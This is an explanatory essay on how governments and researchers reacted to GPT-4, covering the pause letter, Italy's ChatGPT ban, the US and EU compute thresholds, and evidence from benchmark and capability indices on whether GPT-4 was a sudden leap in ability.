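The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, had organised open letters and conferences on advanced AI for years. Its best-known letter is dated 22 March 2023 on the institute's website, but according to Ars Technica's *Fearing loss of control, AI critics call for 6-month pause* (2023), it came out on 29 March, 15 days after GPT-4's release.

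The Future of Life Institute's open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4" for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable and to include every important developer, and governments were to impose it if the laboratories did not agree quickly. During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety rules, which outside experts would enforce through audits. Other AI research could continue.

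The signatories cited OpenAI's own statement that at some point it might be important to get independent review before training new systems, and to limit how fast the compute for them grows. They replied, "That point is now."

The letter used GPT-4 as evidence as well as a threshold. To support its claim that AI was becoming competitive with people at general tasks, the institute cited only OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4 and Microsoft's *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence*. *Pause Giant AI Experiments!* (Akhil, 2023), the institute's newsletter two days later, also included an item on the GPT-4 system card. But most of the works the institute cited on the dangers of AI were older, and the letter's complaint about a race between laboratories referred to "recent months". GPT-4 probably determined the letter's timing and threshold, but the underlying worry already existed.

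The Decoder listed Elon Musk, Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and Emad Mostaque of the image-generation company Stability AI among the business leaders who signed. The researchers included Yoshua Bengio, a winner of the Turing Award, Stuart Russell of Berkeley, and Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of language models. Three researchers from Google's sister company DeepMind signed too. The institute eventually counted 31,810 signatures, though it had to remove some early fakes.

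#### Objections

The institute had cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and others, in support of the letter. Bender, Gebru and their listed co-authors replied that the letter distracted from harms that AI companies were already causing, such as exploiting workers and spreading biased output. They wanted companies to disclose their training data and be accountable for their products. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who had written about the danger of superhuman AI for two decades, refused to sign because he thought six months was far too short. In *Time* magazine, he called for an indefinite worldwide ban on large training runs.

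Others thought a pause would be harmful or unworkable. Andrew Ng, a co-founder of Google Brain, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, argued that it would hold back useful research. Bill Gates doubted that one group of developers could solve anything by stopping. Some suspected Musk's motives for signing, because he had set up a new AI company in early March and stood to gain if OpenAI lost its lead.

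Altman said in April that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. He added that an earlier version had claimed OpenAI was training GPT-5, but that it was not and would not be "for some time". If so, a six-month pause might have delayed OpenAI only a little and its rivals much more.

The phrase "more powerful than GPT-4" was also hard to apply. If it referred to training compute, which OpenAI kept secret, only OpenAI and perhaps Microsoft knew the threshold. If it referred to abilities, a laboratory would have to judge before training whether its next model would exceed GPT-4, and even OpenAI could forecast only a few abilities that early. A workable rule would have needed a numerical threshold that developers could check before training, and governments adopted such thresholds later that year.

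#### What followed the letter

The pause did not happen, and on 10 May Google announced that it was training a new model called Gemini. But governments later took up several of the letter's other proposals. The signatories had asked for highly capable AI systems and "large pools of computational capability" to be tracked, and Biden's October order required companies to report both. They had also asked for public money for safety research, which Britain provided. These ideas were circulating before March, so the resemblance is weak evidence that the letter caused the policies. The letter did bring the proposals to many people who had never heard them. In an April poll of Americans by the research group Rethink Priorities, 51% supported a pause on some kinds of AI research and 25% opposed it.

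In 2025 the institute went further, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until there was broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely and strong public support. That statement has 134,015 signatures, over four times as many as the pause letter. Some developers have since moved closer to the letter's position. Constantin (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Dario Amodei says the AI industry must slow down* that Anthropic's chief executive wants outside evaluators and an exemption from antitrust law so competing companies can coordinate on safety. The 2023 letter had called for companies to coordinate but did not address that legal obstacle.

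### Italy's order against ChatGPT

On 30 March, the day after the pause letter came out, Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. OpenAI responded by blocking ChatGPT there. The Garante's reasons had little to do with GPT-4, although the timing suggests a connection. *Italy temporarily blocks ChatGPT over privacy concerns* (D'Emilio and O'Brien, 2023) links the decision to a data breach. On 20 March, a bug had let some ChatGPT users see the titles of other people's conversations and exposed some subscribers' payment details.

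The Garante also objected that OpenAI had no clear legal basis for collecting personal data to train its models, gave inaccurate information about people and did not check users' ages. These objections applied equally to GPT-3.5. According to Clifford Chance's *The Italian Data Protection Authority halts ChatGPT's data processing* (2023), the authority acted on its own initiative after the breach. Liguori and Foco (2023), in *The Italian Data Protection Authority orders the temporary limitation of the processing*, mention months of heavy media coverage of ChatGPT as background.

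In *ChatGPT* (2023), a statement of 12 April, the Garante gave OpenAI until the end of the month to explain its data use, establish a legal basis for training on users' data and let people, including those who had never used ChatGPT, exercise their rights over their data. OpenAI made changes and restored the service on 28 April.

Canada's privacy commissioner opened an investigation on 4 April after a complaint about ChatGPT. In the United States, the Center for AI and Digital Policy, an advocacy group, asked the Federal Trade Commission on 30 March to stop further commercial releases of GPT-4. Its complaint relied heavily on the risks OpenAI had described in the model's system card.

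### Washington in May

The US government had been working on AI policy before either model appeared. The White House published its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights in October 2022, and NIST, the national standards agency, released a voluntary framework for managing AI risk in January 2023 under a 2020 law. That month, Representative Ted Lieu introduced a resolution, written by ChatGPT, on regulating AI.

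On 4 May, Harris met the heads of Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic at the White House and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products. Biden dropped in, and an official told Reuters that he had tried ChatGPT. The administration announced $140 million for new AI research institutes and said that several companies would let hackers test their models in public that August. The choice of companies fits a reaction to chatbots in general, though GPT-4's release seven weeks earlier had put OpenAI further ahead.

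Altman appeared before a Senate subcommittee on 16 May, with Christina Montgomery of IBM and Marcus. Senator Richard Blumenthal, the chair, opened the hearing with a recording of an AI copy of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Altman proposed a new agency that would license the most capable models. Asked how to set the licensing threshold, he said compute would be the easiest measure, but the threshold might have to fall as developers got more out of the same compute. He preferred to base it on what a model could do, such as manipulate people's beliefs or help create new biological agents.

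Two weeks later the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement in which the signatories put the risk of extinction from AI on a level with pandemics and nuclear war. Altman, Amodei and Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, signed it, as did Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks who had just left Google. The statement did not call for a pause or mention any model, so people who disagreed about the March letter could support it. It showed that concern about extinction was common among leading researchers, but gave governments no instructions.

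### Britain's taskforce and the Bletchley summit

The British government took its first step just before GPT-4's release, when it announced a taskforce on foundation models, large models that developers can adapt to many uses, in a review of foreign and security policy published on 13 March. In April it gave the taskforce £100 million to build British expertise and encourage businesses to adopt the technology, as well as to make it safe. The government's policy paper on AI regulation, published on the same day as the pause letter, proposed no new law and relied on existing regulators.

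The emphasis changed over the next three months. Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic on 24 May, and on 7 June he announced an international summit on AI safety. Later that month he chose the investor Ian Hogarth to lead the taskforce. In April, Hogarth had written in the Financial Times that companies should slow the race towards "God-like AI". He based his argument more on a hundred-million-fold increase over ten years in the compute used for leading models than on any single release.

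The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November. The EU and twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause serious, even catastrophic, harm. Britain turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute to test such models. GPT-4 was not the reason Britain created the taskforce. It more plausibly contributed to the turn towards safety, along with the letter, the extinction statement and the meetings with company heads, but the effects of these four cannot be separated.

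### GPT-4 as a legal yardstick

GPT-4 entered government policy by name in July 2023, when seven American companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House, including outside testing before release. Several of the commitments covered only new models more powerful than those already on the market, and the text named GPT-4 as an example of an existing model. This threshold was much the same as the one in the pause letter and no clearer.

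Biden's executive order of 30 October required companies to report any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations (Federal Register, 2023). They had to tell the government about their training plans, how they protected the model from theft, and the results of their safety tests. Until NIST wrote detailed guidance, the tests they had to report included those on biological weapons, hacking and a model's ability to copy itself, all of which OpenAI's outside testers had examined in GPT-4.

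EU negotiators agreed on a lower threshold in December. Under the AI Act, the strictest rules for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when a model is trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Both figures are totals for the whole of training. Deutsch (2023), in *Here's how the EU will regulate AI tools like OpenAI's ChatGPT*, mistakenly gives the EU figure as operations per second, a measure of computer speed.

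| Model or rule | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of GPT-4's estimated compute |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, estimate | 2.6 × 10²⁴ | 0.12 |
| EU threshold | 10²⁵ | 0.48 |
| GPT-4, estimate | 2.1 × 10²⁵ | 1 |
| US threshold | 10²⁶ | 4.8 |

The EU's line therefore falls between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Experts told Deutsch that GPT-4 was the only existing model that would automatically exceed it. But the model may have fallen short, because Epoch AI's 90% range for GPT-4 begins slightly below the line. If the uncertainty follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that GPT-4 was below the line was roughly one in ten.

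GPT-4 was probably the negotiators' reference point for the threshold in practice, as the best-known model of its generation, but it was not an agreed test case. According to TechCrunch's *EU says incoming rules for general purpose AIs can evolve over time*, Commission officials said that the aim was to cover the current generation of leading models, but that lawmakers had not discussed whether GPT-4 or Gemini would qualify. In *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply*, Techzine complained after the same briefing that nobody could tell which companies the strictest rules were for.

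The American threshold of 10²⁶ FLOP was higher than the training compute of any model known at the time. GPT-4 had used about a fifth of that amount, and even the top of its estimated range was less than half. Compute had grown an estimated eightfold from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and another increase of that size would have brought OpenAI's next model to 1.7 × 10²⁶ FLOP, above the threshold. The order also covered computing clusters with a theoretical maximum speed of at least 10²⁰ operations a second. The 25,000 chips that Epoch AI lists for GPT-4 had a combined maximum of 7.8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, about a thirteenth of that speed. At realistic speeds, they would have needed 300 to 500 days to reach 10²⁶ FLOP.

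Both governments chose compute because a company can calculate it before training starts. The EU AI Act's *Recital 111* calls it only "one of the relevant approximations" of a model's abilities, which may become clear only after release. The recital also counts compute used to generate training data and for fine-tuning, so GPT-4's legal total would be somewhat higher than an estimate of its main training run. Compute is a weak measure because, as Altman had told the Senate, better methods let developers build an equally capable model with less of it. The European Commission can change the threshold as the technology develops, and it can also classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk on other grounds.

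#### Where the rules stand in late 2026

The American reporting rule lasted less than 15 months. President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, according to a note in the U.S. Code. California used the same threshold, 10²⁶ operations, to define a "frontier model" in a safety law it passed in September 2025.

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 instead sets up a voluntary arrangement for companies to give the government early access to their most advanced models. It does not authorise compulsory licensing, according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026) reported that Trump's adviser David Sacks had secured a 30-day limit on testing before release, while others wanted the system to be mandatory.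 The Washington Times (2026) noted that the order covers models above a certain level of hacking ability. Federal policy has therefore moved from the compute measure that Altman called easiest towards the capability measure he preferred, but compliance is now voluntary.

Developers of general-purpose models have had to follow the EU's rules since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. The Commission can demand access to a model for testing, fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or have a model withdrawn, according to its document *The Commissions' enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*. It prefers to begin with technical discussions. Companies have until August 2027 to bring older models into line, which would include GPT-4 if OpenAI still offered it in Europe.

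Reed Smith's *EU AI Act next level applies as of 2 August 2026* points out that an amendment has postponed the rules for high-risk uses of AI in areas such as hiring, education and border control. Those uses were the core of the Commission's original proposal. The rules for general-purpose models, which the proposal did not include, took effect first.

### What moved governments

People often say that a sudden step in AI wakes governments up in a way that gradual progress would not. The drafting history of the AI Act is the best available test, because negotiators left dated texts behind. Uuk (2026), in *ChatGPT Didn't Break the AI Act. It Showed Why Adaptive Regulation Matters*, lays out the early stages:

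- In April 2021 the Commission proposed to regulate AI according to its use, with no separate rules for general-purpose models.
- In August 2021 the Future of Life Institute and others warned about this gap in a public consultation.
- In November 2021 Slovenia, which was chairing the Council of national governments, suggested that such systems might need their own treatment.
- During 2022 France took over the chair and developed the idea into a proposal.

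Uuk works for the institute and has an interest in showing that its warning came early, but an official record supports the main point. The Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022) shows that EU governments had agreed to apply some of the high-risk requirements to general-purpose AI. It was published six days after ChatGPT's launch, which was too little time to negotiate that position.

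The position was weak, however, because the requirements would apply only after a consultation, an impact assessment and a further legal act to spell them out. Dragoș Tudorache, one of the two members leading the work in Parliament, told Table.Media's *AI rapporteur* (2023) in May that the Council had thought the previous autumn that it was too early to regulate models like ChatGPT. "I think the reality has changed since the fall," he said, and he guessed that quite a few governments agreed.

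Parliament's work sped up before GPT-4 was public. Bird & Bird's *EU lawmakers debate how to respond to rise of ChatGTP* describes an early proposal by Tudorache and his co-negotiator Brando Benifei to classify systems that write complex texts without human oversight as high-risk. They then drew up a much fuller plan that included outside audits of a model's performance, safety and interpretability. News of it came out on 14 March, the day OpenAI released GPT-4, so they must have written it before the release. In April, members postponed a committee vote to rethink their plans, which Agence Europe's *AI Act, emergence of new artificial intelligence systems such as ChatGPT* attributes to the new systems. GPT-4 may have contributed to that delay, but Parliament was already planning to regulate such systems.

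Parliament adopted its position on 14 June, which placed direct obligations on developers of foundation models. Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter (2024), in *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*, call this position the first draft to take full account of general-purpose AI, and say that ChatGPT's popularity had surprised legislators. France, Germany and Italy resisted in the autumn, and the final talks lasted 36 hours. Negotiators added the compute threshold during these later negotiations, and it is the part of the Act where GPT-4's influence is most plausible.

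More than a year of discussion had produced a clause that postponed the hard decisions, but about six months after ChatGPT's launch Parliament had a set of binding duties. This supports the claim that a shock makes governments act faster. Part of the difference would have arisen anyway, because it was Parliament's turn to amend the text and Parliament often wants stricter rules than the Council. The Berkman Klein Center (2023) considered the timing lucky, because Parliament could still add new provisions when ChatGPT appeared.

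The shock, though, was a sudden increase in public use. ChatGPT's developers had not regarded its underlying model as a fundamental advance. GPT-3 was a large technical step when OpenAI published it in May 2020, but ordinary people had no simple way to use it, and the AI law that the European Commission proposed eleven months later took no account of such models. ChatGPT was a smaller advance that anyone could try, and it had a great effect on European policy.

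Bruce Reed, Biden's deputy chief of staff, described similar influences on the president. He told the Associated Press that Biden had seen fake AI images of himself and his dog and had learned how software could copy a person's voice from a few seconds of recording. He said *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning*, whose villain is a rogue AI, had given Biden more to worry about. None of these examples depends on how much better GPT-4 was than GPT-3.5.

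GPT-4 had a clearer effect among researchers. Hinton told MIT Technology Review in May 2023 that he had suddenly changed his mind about whether machines would become more intelligent than people, and the magazine reported that new models such as GPT-4 had stunned him. Yet when he explained his fears to the New York Times that month, he compared the technology with what it had been five years earlier and imagined the same change again. That argument would have been just as strong if the same progress had arrived in smaller steps. Bengio has traced his change of view to ChatGPT and the months he spent thinking about it.

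## Whether hidden checkpoints and rivals made the jump look sudden

GPT-4 may have looked sudden only because the public saw so little of what led up to it. OpenAI had saved many checkpoints of the model before the version it released, and Google and Anthropic had language models that few outsiders could use. If this explanation is right, someone who had tested every checkpoint and every laboratory's unreleased models throughout 2022 would have seen ability rise smoothly.

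"Smoothly" could mean that there were no large gaps between one model and the next, or that ability rose no faster than before. Ability can rise faster than before even when each gap is small. On the invented coding curve used earlier to illustrate OpenAI's forecast, the pass rate rose from 47% for GPT-3.5 to 67% for GPT-4. A model with about a third of GPT-4's compute would pass 58% of the time. If OpenAI had released that model too, the 20-point gap would have become two gaps of 11 and 9 points. Any laboratory can shrink its gaps by releasing more versions, so small gaps are weak evidence of how fast ability rose.

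If OpenAI had released checkpoints from GPT-4's own run, the public would have seen many small steps in the summer of 2022 instead of one large step in March 2023, but the rise would still have been steep. If the run lasted between 62 and 104 days, as Epoch AI's figures imply, it passed GPT-3.5's estimated compute within the first two weeks and used the rest of its compute over the next two or three months. A checkpoint from the middle of a run is usually somewhat weaker than a model trained to finish at that point, because developers make smaller adjustments towards the end of training so that the model can settle.

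### Christiano and Yudkowsky on gradual and abrupt progress

The question matters to a longer argument about whether AI progress will be continuous. Paul Christiano, who led work on aligning language models at OpenAI before founding the Alignment Research Center, expects that it will. In *Takeoff Speeds* (2018) he argued that before anyone builds an extremely powerful AI, someone will build a slightly worse one that will already have changed the world. His reasoning is mainly economic. If an ability is worth a lot of money, many groups will compete to build it and will sell poor versions before good ones exist. On this view, large jumps are most likely in small fields where few people were trying.

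Christiano also made his view measurable by predicting that world economic output will double over some four-year period before it first doubles within a single year. At the growth rates of recent decades, a doubling takes about twenty years.

Eliezer Yudkowsky expects abrupt steps. One of his main examples is the human brain, which is only about three times the size of a chimpanzee's and built on a similar plan, yet only humans have gone to the moon. Another is the first nuclear reactor, which workers built by stacking layers of uranium and graphite. Each layer changed the pile only a little, but after the last one the chain reaction could sustain itself. Yudkowsky thinks AI may have similar thresholds, where a small technical improvement has enormous consequences. Christiano replied to the brain example that evolution had not been selecting for the ability to invent technology, whereas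 AI companies work directly on whatever is useful.

The two debated this in writing in late 2021 and struggled to find a near-term event on which they clearly disagreed. They settled on the International Mathematical Olympiad. Christiano put the chance that an AI would reach a gold-medal score by the end of 2025 at 8%, and Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind reached that score in July 2025, but this is only weak evidence for Yudkowsky's view because the two forecasts were only a factor of two apart.

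Each side could cite GPT-4 as support. About two weeks after the release, Yudkowsky told the podcaster Lex Fridman that it was a bit smarter than he had thought this technology would become through scaling, but he did not present it as the kind of threshold he had warned about. Christiano's argument fits how OpenAI made the model, using far more compute and accurately forecasting its loss. But as Yudkowsky had argued before GPT-4, one cannot tell from a smooth loss curve when a model will acquire a particular ability. GPT-4 did not come close to testing Christiano's prediction about the world economy, and Yudkowsky's main concern is AI that can improve itself. The narrower question of whether GPT-4 was ahead of its time is easier to check.

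### Checkpoints and older models

The best-known glimpse of GPT-4's intermediate versions comes from *Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence* (2023), in which Sébastien Bubeck and colleagues at Microsoft asked GPT-4 to draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for describing pictures in code. The version they tested worked only with text, so it had to place the legs, body and horn without seeing the result. They made the same request three times over about a month while OpenAI was still refining the model, and the drawings became clearly more detailed. To check that the model wasn't just repeating memorised code, they deleted the horn from a drawing's code and asked GPT-4 to put it back, which it did in the right place.

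In a talk at MIT in the spring of 2023, Bubeck said that GPT-4's unicorn drawings kept improving as OpenAI continued training, then got worse when it began training the model for safety. The released model was therefore worse at this task than an earlier, unreleased version.

The unicorn drawings are good evidence that GPT-4 changed a lot after OpenAI finished pretraining it in August 2022. They are little help in judging the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because even the crudest of the three came from a version of GPT-4. Three drawings are also a very small sample, and the same model can produce quite different pictures from the same prompt.

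The bar exam allows a longer view, because Katz and colleagues gave the multiple-choice section to a series of older models as well:

| Model | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| text-ada-001 | 8.5% |
| text-curie-001 | 22.8% |
| text-babbage-001 | 23.9% |
| text-davinci-001 | 34.2% |
| text-davinci-003 | 45.1% |
| ChatGPT (early version) | 49.2% |
| GPT-4 (early version) | 75.7% |

The smallest model, text-ada-001, did much worse than guessing, presumably because it often failed to give a usable answer. The even older GPT-2 could not handle the prompts consistently. Katz and colleagues compared the rise with the sudden gains other researchers had seen on other benchmarks.

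The first three models in this list are smaller products that OpenAI sold alongside text-davinci-001, so the change from 8.5% to 34.2% is mostly an effect of size. Only the last four models follow one another in time, and the largest gap is between the final two. OpenAI had versions of GPT-4 that might have scored between 49% and 76%, but it has not published bar exam results for them.

How far GPT-4 was ahead of this trend depends on the date of text-davinci-001. Katz and colleagues date it to 2020, when GPT-3 came out. By that date, scores rose 15 points in the two and a half years before ChatGPT's launch, and GPT-4 was about four years ahead by AI Impacts' formula. But OpenAI didn't make its instruction-following models the default until January 2022. If the trend starts then, scores had been rising almost three times as fast, and GPT-4 was a little over one year ahead.

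Some progress before GPT-4 was also easy to miss. Katz and colleagues had the models rank their answers, and recorded how often the right one was among the top two or three. These are averages over the seven subjects in the exam:

| Position of the right answer | Guessing | text-davinci-003 | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 25% | 45% | 49% | 76% |
| First or second | 50% | 60% | 68% | 86% |
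| First, second or third | 75% | 77% | 89% | 97% |

ChatGPT's exam score was only 4 points higher than text-davinci-003's, but it was much better at ruling out the worst option. This finer measure shows gains that the exam score missed, although GPT-4 still improved by 18 points at ranking the right answer in its top two. The prompt may explain part of ChatGPT's advantage. On an older exam, with Bommarito and Katz's best prompt and settings, text-davinci-003 had ranked the right answer in its top three 88% of the time.

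### OpenAI's policy of gradual release

OpenAI says the purpose of iterative deployment is to avoid sudden jumps in what the public sees. Altman explained the policy to Stanford students in a talk recorded in Stanford eCorner's *Is Developing AI Worth the Money?* (2024). He said OpenAI would not be a good neighbour if it built a human-level AI in a basement while the world carried on unaware. Releasing imperfect products gives people time to learn how to use them and governments time to react. He called ChatGPT "mildly embarrassing at best" and said it was better to ship such a product than to surprise people later.

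In March 2024 Lex Fridman asked Sam Altman whether there would be more leaps like ChatGPT. Altman replied that to him it all felt "pretty continuous", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*. Fridman said it did not feel that way from outside. Altman took this as a sign that OpenAI might be "missing the mark", since it did not want to shock the world, and suggested that it should perhaps release models in even smaller steps. He had no plan for this, but thought OpenAI might release GPT-5 differently. Fridman pointed out that people like milestones, and Altman admitted that OpenAI did too.

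Altman's account of how OpenAI makes progress also suggests small steps. He recalled Sutskever saying something like the company multiplies 200 medium-sized things together into one giant thing. If so, staff would have seen improvements arrive one at a time, while the public got them all at once. Altman also said that much of the world started to believe in the technology when ChatGPT came out, and he credited its interface and post-training more than the underlying model.

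His view deserves some weight because he could see versions that outsiders could not. But he was speaking a year after the release and defending a policy he had just called one of the best things OpenAI had done. The step also looked large to Gates, who saw GPT-4 at the September 2022 demonstration, six months before the public did, and was astonished.

The policy also did little to make this step more gradual. OpenAI released several GPT-3.5 models, whose bar exam scores filled in the range below 50%, but nothing between them and GPT-4. Microsoft's Bing came closest to an intermediate release, but it already ran on GPT-4.

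### What Google and Anthropic had in 2022

Google was already holding back chatbots before OpenAI began selling them. It presented LaMDA, a model trained for conversation, in May 2021. The public heard most about it in June 2022, when the Google engineer Blake Lemoine said he believed it was sentient. That August, Google let a limited number of people try LaMDA on a few narrow tasks in an app. Google opened its chatbot Bard, which used a smaller version of LaMDA, in March 2023, a week after GPT-4's release.

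Google's strongest general model was PaLM, which it described in April 2022 but did not offer to the public. In October 2022, *Scaling Instruction-Finetuned Language Models* (Chung et al.) described Flan-PaLM, a version trained further on more than 1,800 tasks written as instructions. Google published the weights of smaller models trained in the same way, but not those of Flan-PaLM.

Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees founded in 2021, also had an early chatbot. In *Core Views on AI Safety* (2023), the company said it trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and chose to use it for safety research instead of releasing it. It began offering Claude to customers once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. Anthropic launched Claude publicly on 14 March 2023, the same day as GPT-4.

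ChatGPT was much less of a technical break than it seemed, because Google and Anthropic already had similar chatbots. If the two companies had released their chatbots as soon as they worked, the public could have talked to something like ChatGPT months earlier. But these chatbots would explain why the step to GPT-4 looked sudden only if at least one of them was much more capable than GPT-3.5.

OpenAI's table of academic benchmarks gives a way to check this. The last column below shows how much of the gap between GPT-3.5's and GPT-4's scores the best earlier result had already closed.

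| Benchmark | GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 | GPT-4's lead over best earlier result | Share of the step already covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 9.8 | 9.7 | 1% |
| AI2 Reasoning Challenge | 11.1 | 9.8 | 12% |
| MMLU | 16.4 | 11.2 | 32% |
| WinoGrande | 5.9 | 2.4 | 59% |
| GSM-8K | 34.9 | 4.7 | 87% |
| DROP | 16.8 | −7.5 | All of it |

Earlier systems had closed most of the gap between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on GSM-8K and DROP, but both were specialists. The one on GSM-8K was a version of DeepMind's Chinchilla trained to solve math word problems. PaLM, a general model, had closed over half of the gap on WinoGrande, where the gap was small. On MMLU, which covers the most subjects, Flan-PaLM had closed about a third of it by working through each question many times and taking the most common answer. When it answered directly, it scored 72.2%, only 2.2 points above GPT-3.5.

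There is less evidence about Claude. In November 2022 Stanford researchers published HELM, which compared 30 language models on the same tests. One was an Anthropic model with 52 billion parameters that the public could not use. It ranked among the three most accurate, but text-davinci-002, which OpenAI was already selling, came first. The Anthropic model may not have been the Claude of that time, but the result suggests that Anthropic was close to GPT-3.5's level.

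The amount of compute also makes a hidden rival to GPT-4 unlikely. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4 used about eight times as much as PaLM, and no public evidence suggests that another laboratory was training a model of GPT-4's size in 2022. GPT-4 was itself the most important model hidden from the public in late 2022.

### What rivals released after GPT-4

ChatGPT's success gave Google and Anthropic strong commercial reasons to release whatever models they had. If either had an unreleased model as good as GPT-4, it should have appeared within a few months. The best check is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), in which Epoch AI combines results from more than 50 benchmarks into a single score for a model's general ability. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* introduced the method in 2025.

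#### How the index works

A single benchmark is a poor measure over several years. An easy one cannot separate strong models that all score nearly 100%, and a hard one cannot separate weak models that all score nearly zero. Testing bodies have the same difficulty when students sit different exams, and they solve it with item response theory, which estimates the ability of the students and the difficulty of the questions together. Epoch AI's *Methodology* applies this idea to models:

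expected score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, which is its ECI score, and D is the benchmark's difficulty. If the two are equal, the model should score 50%. The slope α determines how sharply scores rise as ability passes that point. Suppose two benchmarks both have a difficulty of 120, one with a slope of 0.08 and the other with a slope of 0.21, which are the values Epoch AI reports for two real benchmarks. The scores it gives three models from 2023 would then lead to these results:

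| Model | ECI | Shallow benchmark | Steep benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 126.2 | 62% | 79% |
| Claude 2 | 119.5 | 49% | 47% |
| PaLM 2-L | 114.7 | 40% | 25% |

Epoch AI estimates C, D and α together from the published scores. Benchmarks can be compared because some models have been tested on several of them. Epoch AI then sets the scale by fixing Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The calculation doesn't use release dates or training compute, so neither directly raises a model's score.

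The size of a gap between ECI scores is harder to interpret than their ranking. *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the ECI to IQ. Going from 115 to 130 need not be the same increase in intelligence as going from 85 to 100, because the spacing comes from the statistical model. Dividing a gain in ECI points by a yearly rate requires the same caution.

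#### GPT-4's year at the top

Epoch AI gives these scores for leading models from early 2023 to early 2024:

| Model | Release | ECI | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-65B (Meta) | February 2023 | 109.7 | 101.7–114.1 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 126.2 | 120.8–130.1 |
| PaLM 2-L (Google) | May 2023 | 114.7 | 106.0–127.1 |
| Claude 2 (Anthropic) | July 2023 | 119.5 | 113.4–123.8 |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro (Google) | December 2023 | 116.9 | 110.6–119.7 |
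| Claude 3 Opus (Anthropic) | February 2024 | 126.5 | 122.1–128.9 |

PaLM 2-L came out two months after GPT-4 and scored more than 11 points lower. Claude 2 came out four months after GPT-4 and was still almost 7 points behind it. The error ranges overlap, but if the errors are independent and roughly follow a bell curve, there is about a 94% chance that GPT-4 was truly better than Claude 2, and a similar chance that it was better than PaLM 2-L.

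The scores are fairly noisy. Epoch AI gives the June 2023 version of GPT-4 121.9, more than 4 points below the March version. It also places Claude Instant, Anthropic's smaller and cheaper model, slightly above Claude 2. A 4-point gap between two models from this period is therefore weak evidence of a real difference, but the 11-point gap to Google's best model is much stronger evidence.

GPT-4 led the index for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus passed it on 29 February 2024. According to Epoch AI, the next-longest lead was 98 days. Claude 3 Opus scored only 0.3 points higher, so GPT-4's lead did not clearly end that day. A stricter test would date the end to about June 2024, with the release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the first model to lead the index with a score near the top of GPT-4's range. The lead could also have been slightly shorter, because Epoch AI's table has no score for Gemini Ultra,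 Google's largest model at the time, which became available to subscribers three weeks before Claude 3 Opus.

The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive* points out that a long lead can come from an exceptional model or from slow competitors. Few companies could train a model at GPT-4's scale in 2023, so weak competition probably accounts for part of GPT-4's 352-day lead. But a company with an unreleased model as good as GPT-4 would not have needed a year to catch up, so the long lead is evidence against hidden rivals.

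Dating models by the end of their training instead of their release probably makes this 352-day lead longer. If GPT-4's training ended on 31 August 2022, Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus 547 days later. The lead is shorter than 547 days because Anthropic must have finished training Claude 3 Opus some time before releasing it. But it would be shorter than 352 days only if Anthropic had held its model for longer than the six and a half months that OpenAI held GPT-4.

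#### Why the index says little about 2022

A direct test would compare GPT-4 with all the models of 2022 on one scale, but Epoch AI's public index leaves out models released before 2023 because they have few scores on the benchmarks it uses. To be included, a model normally needs at least four scores between 10% and 90%, after an adjustment that makes the benchmarks comparable, and many newer benchmarks are so hard that an old model would score close to zero. Outsiders also cannot run new tests on models that Google and DeepMind never released, so the scores for those models depend on which benchmarks the developers chose at the time.

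For Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, the group relaxed its rules and accepted models from before 2023 with as few as three scores. It warned that their ranges are very wide:

| Model | Date | Available to outsiders | ECI | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (DeepMind) | December 2021 | No | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 |
| InstructGPT (OpenAI) | January 2022 | Yes | 104.6 | 80.0–111.7 |
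| GPT-3.5 (OpenAI) | March 2022 | Yes | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 |
| Chinchilla (DeepMind) | March 2022 | No | 111.0 | 89.9–116.4 |
| PaLM (Google) | April 2022 | No | 114.6 | 98.9–118.8 |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Yes | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 |

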